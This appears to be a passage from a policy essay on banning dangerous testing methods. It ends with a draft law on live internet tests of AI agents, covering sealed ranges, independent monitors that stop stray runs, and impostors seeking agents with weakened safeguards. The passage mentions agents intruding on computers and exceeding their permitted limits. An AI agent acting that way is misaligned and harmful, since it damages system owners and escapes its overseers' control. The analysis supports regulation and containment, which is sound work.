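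A company that develops a replacement safety test bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use the published method for free, so each company may wait for another to act. Public money or an industry levy solves this. The American government, for example, funded stockpile stewardship, its replacement for nuclear test explosions, on a scale that no single laboratory could have matched. But the organisations that receive such money also advise on whether the replacement works and how much more funding it needs. A funder can reduce that conflict of interest by paying separate groups to develop the method and to validate it.

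### Keeping a duty to test

If the law forbids a test and requires nothing in its place, the cheapest response is to stop looking for the danger the test was meant to detect. A separate duty to assess that danger makes this unlawful. Recent AI laws include such duties, though they differ in how much they require.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from 2028, comply with it, and hire an auditor every year. The attorney general can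 seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's 2026 laws create no comparable duty. Under SB 813, the state designates "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says that no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. These laws make it easier to find a credible assessor. SB 813 also gives developers a modest reason to hire one, since a court can consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

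The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety and Security* (2025) explains how they can comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but it commits developers who sign it to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

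| | Illinois SB 315 | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment | Under its published framework, from 2028 | Under its published framework, by an earlier law | State-of-the-art evaluations |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Optional | External evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Required test method | None | None | None, but a list of examples |

If a law doesn't require a particular testing method, developers can switch methods when another law restricts one and still comply. This flexibility is useful, but it also lets them switch to a worse method. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and doesn't have to test the model. If the framework promises only a weak test, the company can pass the audit by running that test.

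Illinois requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which gives developers a reason not to weaken their tests quietly. If a company's framework had promised live cyber tests and the company replaced them with simulations, there would probably be a dated public explanation of the change. Researchers rarely have such evidence of substitution in AI.

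The EU code sets a higher standard, "state of the art", but that presumably means the best lawful method, so banning the best method would lower the standard. The code also accepts "proxy evaluations for classified materials" without specifying how a developer should show that a proxy predicts the real danger.

The code's requirement for external evaluators has a similar weakness. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer need not use them if the model has already proved as safe as a comparable one, or if the developer makes reasonable efforts to find evaluators and fails. A restriction that scared off qualified evaluators could therefore excuse the developer from external testing before release. The code partly guards against this after release, because developers who sign it promise to give an adequate number of evaluators free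 access and, much like a safe harbour, not to retaliate legally or technically against those who follow set rules.

These duties also cover only some dangers. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a developer that never tests an image model for CSAM would not violate the Illinois duty.

### Recording what testers do

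A legislator cannot tell whether a substitute is worse without knowing what testers switched to. Regular reports on methods, numbers of tests and accidents would supply most of the figures in the opening formula, as ECHA's survey of paper makers did for thermal paper. The reports should start before the restriction is public, because testers may change their behaviour as soon as they hear of it.

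California will collect some of this information. Each designated verification organisation must report on its standards and methods each year, so the state may notice if assessors drop a technique. In Illinois, a state agency must report each year from 2029 and may recommend changes to the law. But the incidents that developers must report there are mostly those involving catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries. The intrusions during Anthropic's cyber tests would probably have been too minor to require a report, even though legislators would need to know about such accidents to judge a restriction on testing.

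Reporting fails when honest answers expose testers to punishment. A company that fears prosecution for every stray run will define "stray" narrowly so that it has fewer to report. Separating routine reports from enforcement encourages candour, though serious or deliberate harm still has to reach prosecutors. A legislature can let a review date pass, or renew the rule without reading the reports. An expiry date forces a decision, but it could also end a useful ban if parliament is too busy to renew it.

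### The case for a strict ban without a replacement

Some supporters of strict rules think all these provisions weaken the incentive to invent alternatives. They argue that if a ban waits for an alternative, industry has a reason never to find one, whereas a firm ban makes an alternative valuable at once. Economists and lawyers call a rule technology-forcing if it demands a result that existing technology cannot deliver.

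The American Clean Air Act of 1970 is the usual example of a rule that succeeded in forcing an industry to adopt new technology. It required new cars to cut several pollutants by about 90% within a few years. Carmakers protested that they could not comply, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Regulators and Congress still had to postpone the full standards, some of them into the 1980s, as Gerard and Lave (2005) recount in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*. A similar rule failed in California, which in 1990 required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of large carmakers' 1998 sales, then dropped that target in 1996 because batteries were not ready.

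Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued more broadly that well-designed environmental rules prompt innovations that can partly or more than fully offset the cost of compliance, a claim now known as the Porter hypothesis. Other economists objected that companies would not normally need a law to discover profitable improvements. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) separated a weak version, in which rules stimulate innovation, from a strong one, in which companies end up more profitable. In their data on American manufacturing, research spending rose after compliance costs rose, but patents did not. The review *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) found fairly clear support for the weak version and mixed evidence for the strong one.

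Only the weak version matters for testing bans, since a better test can be worth having even if it saves nobody money. But more innovation does not guarantee a better substitute. Biggi and colleagues found that patents on persistent, toxic relatives of the banned chemicals increased after the Stockholm Convention. Car exhaust is also a favourable case because an inspector can measure it and see whether an invention works. A new safety test is harder to judge, particularly if the ban prevents anyone from comparing it with the old one.

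Whether a strict ban is worthwhile depends heavily on how much sooner the alternative arrives. Suppose that the old test does 2 units of net harm a year, while the crude substitute does 4, because it misses so much. A good alternative would produce a net benefit of 5 a year and would arrive in eight years without a ban. If a ban brings it forward to year $t$, the net harm over those eight years is

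$$4t-5(8-t)=9t-40.$$

Waiting causes 2 × 8 = 16 units of harm, so the ban is better if $t$ is less than about 6.2. The ban has a net benefit of 13 if an alternative arrives after three years, but a net harm of 23 if it takes seven. The evidence from cosmetics suggests that a deadline can speed up methods that are already nearly complete, but it gives much less reason to expect a quick replacement for long-term toxicity studies.

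The critics' stronger argument against exemptions is practical. Each exemption gives companies something to lobby for and gives applicants a reason to exaggerate how much they need the old method. Officials must then spend time checking those claims. Large firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff, while a university group may give up. A permit scheme could therefore leave most of the dangerous testing with the companies that have the greatest interest in reassuring results. Opening permits to outsiders on equal terms reduces this risk only if somebody also pays for their applications and equipment.

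### Bans that should not wait for an alternative

Some methods should be illegal whatever testers do instead. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with untreated syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis, and kept many from treatment after penicillin became available. The study's critics did not have to propose another way of learning how the disease progresses, because participants have a right not to be used in this way, however valuable the findings are.

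A legislator who accepts that claim should leave out the permits and the conditional end date. The other provisions still make sense because doctors still need to learn about the disease. The state can fund ethical research, require safety tests by lawful methods and record what researchers do. Reasonable people will disagree about which methods to ban this way. Many would include any experiment on competent adults without their consent, while animal tests are more contested.

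### A rule against live internet tests, drafted twice

Suppose a parliament wants to stop AI agents from breaking into real computers during tests. An agent here is a model that can act by itself, for example by browsing websites or running programs. A bare ban might consist of one sentence:

> No one may test an AI agent that has access to the public internet.

A fuller rule, drafted with the earlier provisions in mind, might read:

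1. An organisation that tests, trains or privately uses an AI agent must keep it from entering, altering or disrupting any computer system whose owner has not agreed. This applies to every agent sold in this country, wherever the organisation runs it.
2. Tests with weakened safeguards must take place in a sealed environment, unless the regulator has approved the tester for live work.
3. The regulator may approve developers and outsiders on the same terms. They must show that they can contain an agent, and the owners of all targets must confirm their consent to the regulator. A separate organisation must run the monitor that stops stray runs. The regulator must decide within 30 days and give reasons for a refusal.
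4. Live tests of a particular question must end once an independent panel finds that sealed tests answer it well enough, and after four years in any case unless parliament renews the permission.
5. A levy on large developers will fund a shared sealed test range, free for approved outsiders, and studies that compare sealed tests with live ones.
6. Before releasing an agent, its developer must estimate how often it exceeds its permitted limits, using the best lawful method, and give approved outsiders enough access to check.
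7. Testers must report the number and type of their tests each year, and any stray run within 72 hours. Their first report must cover the year before the government announced this rule. The regulator must publish the totals and review the rule after two years.

The developer has several easy responses to the bare ban. It can seal its tests, as parliament wants, but the ban doesn't require the sealed tests to be any good. It can run the old tests through a foreign subsidiary, or call them training. It can also release the agent untested and study what happens when customers use it, since customers aren't testing the agent and may lawfully connect it to the internet. The public then takes part in an uncontrolled trial, as patients do when they take a drug that nobody has tested on people like them.

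A developer cannot avoid the fuller rule by relabelling the test or moving it abroad, because clause 1 covers training and private use anywhere in the world. Clause 6 prevents the developer from releasing an agent it has not assessed. The developer can still choose an easy sealed test and claim that nothing better is lawful. The regulator needs enough technical staff to challenge that claim, and they can use the comparisons in clause 5 as evidence.

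The bare ban hurts an outside evaluator more than the developer. The evaluator may have no sealed range and little money for lawyers, and the developer can cite the ban as a reason to refuse access to an unreleased agent. The evaluator may then turn to open-weight models on its own machines, or stop testing agents. Under the fuller rule, it gets access to the agent, use of a range at no charge and a chance to run live tests. The 30-day decision could still be too slow if the developer plans to release its agent in three weeks. Approving the organisation in advance, rather than each experiment, would largely solve this, though the regulator would then know less about any single test.

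The bad-faith applicant wants to use a powerful agent to break into companies. The bare ban hardly affects this person, who was already willing to commit a crime and can download an open-weight model. Its one advantage here is that it offers no permits. Under the fuller rule, which does, the applicant may pose as a researcher to get an agent with weakened safeguards.

The regulator can make things harder for an impostor by contacting the owners of the proposed targets itself, so a forged letter of consent will not work. It can also require the agent to stay on the developer's servers or the shared range, where a separate monitor can stop the run. A patient impostor might still set up a company, consent to attacks on its computers, and use the techniques elsewhere. The regulator could confine the most dangerous agents to the shared range and keep the attack code there, but the impostor could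 still remember which techniques worked.

The opening formula allows a rough comparison of the two drafts. In this invented example, an old live test does 10 units of harm and its findings prevent 20. A sealed test does 1 unit of harm, and its findings prevent 10 under the bare ban, or 15 under the fuller rule if the research money improves the test. Live tests that move abroad still do 10 units of harm and prevent 20, while approved live tests do 2 and prevent 20.

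| Per former live test | Bare ban | Fuller rule | Fuller rule, but sealed tests do not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes a sealed test | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Stops | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Remains live | 15%, abroad | 10%, approved | 10%, approved |
| Change in direct harm | −8 | −8.95 | −8.95 |
| Information lost | 12 | 5.25 | 9.5 |
| Net change | +4 | −3.7 | +0.55 |

With these numbers, the fuller rule is better than the bare ban in both cases, but it is better than the old live tests only if the sealed tests improve. If Parliament passed every clause except the levy, the result could be slightly worse than the old live tests. The table also omits the harm an impostor could do. If the fuller rule replaced 1,000 live tests, its net gain would be 3,700 units, and a single successful impostor who did more harm than that would wipe out the gain.
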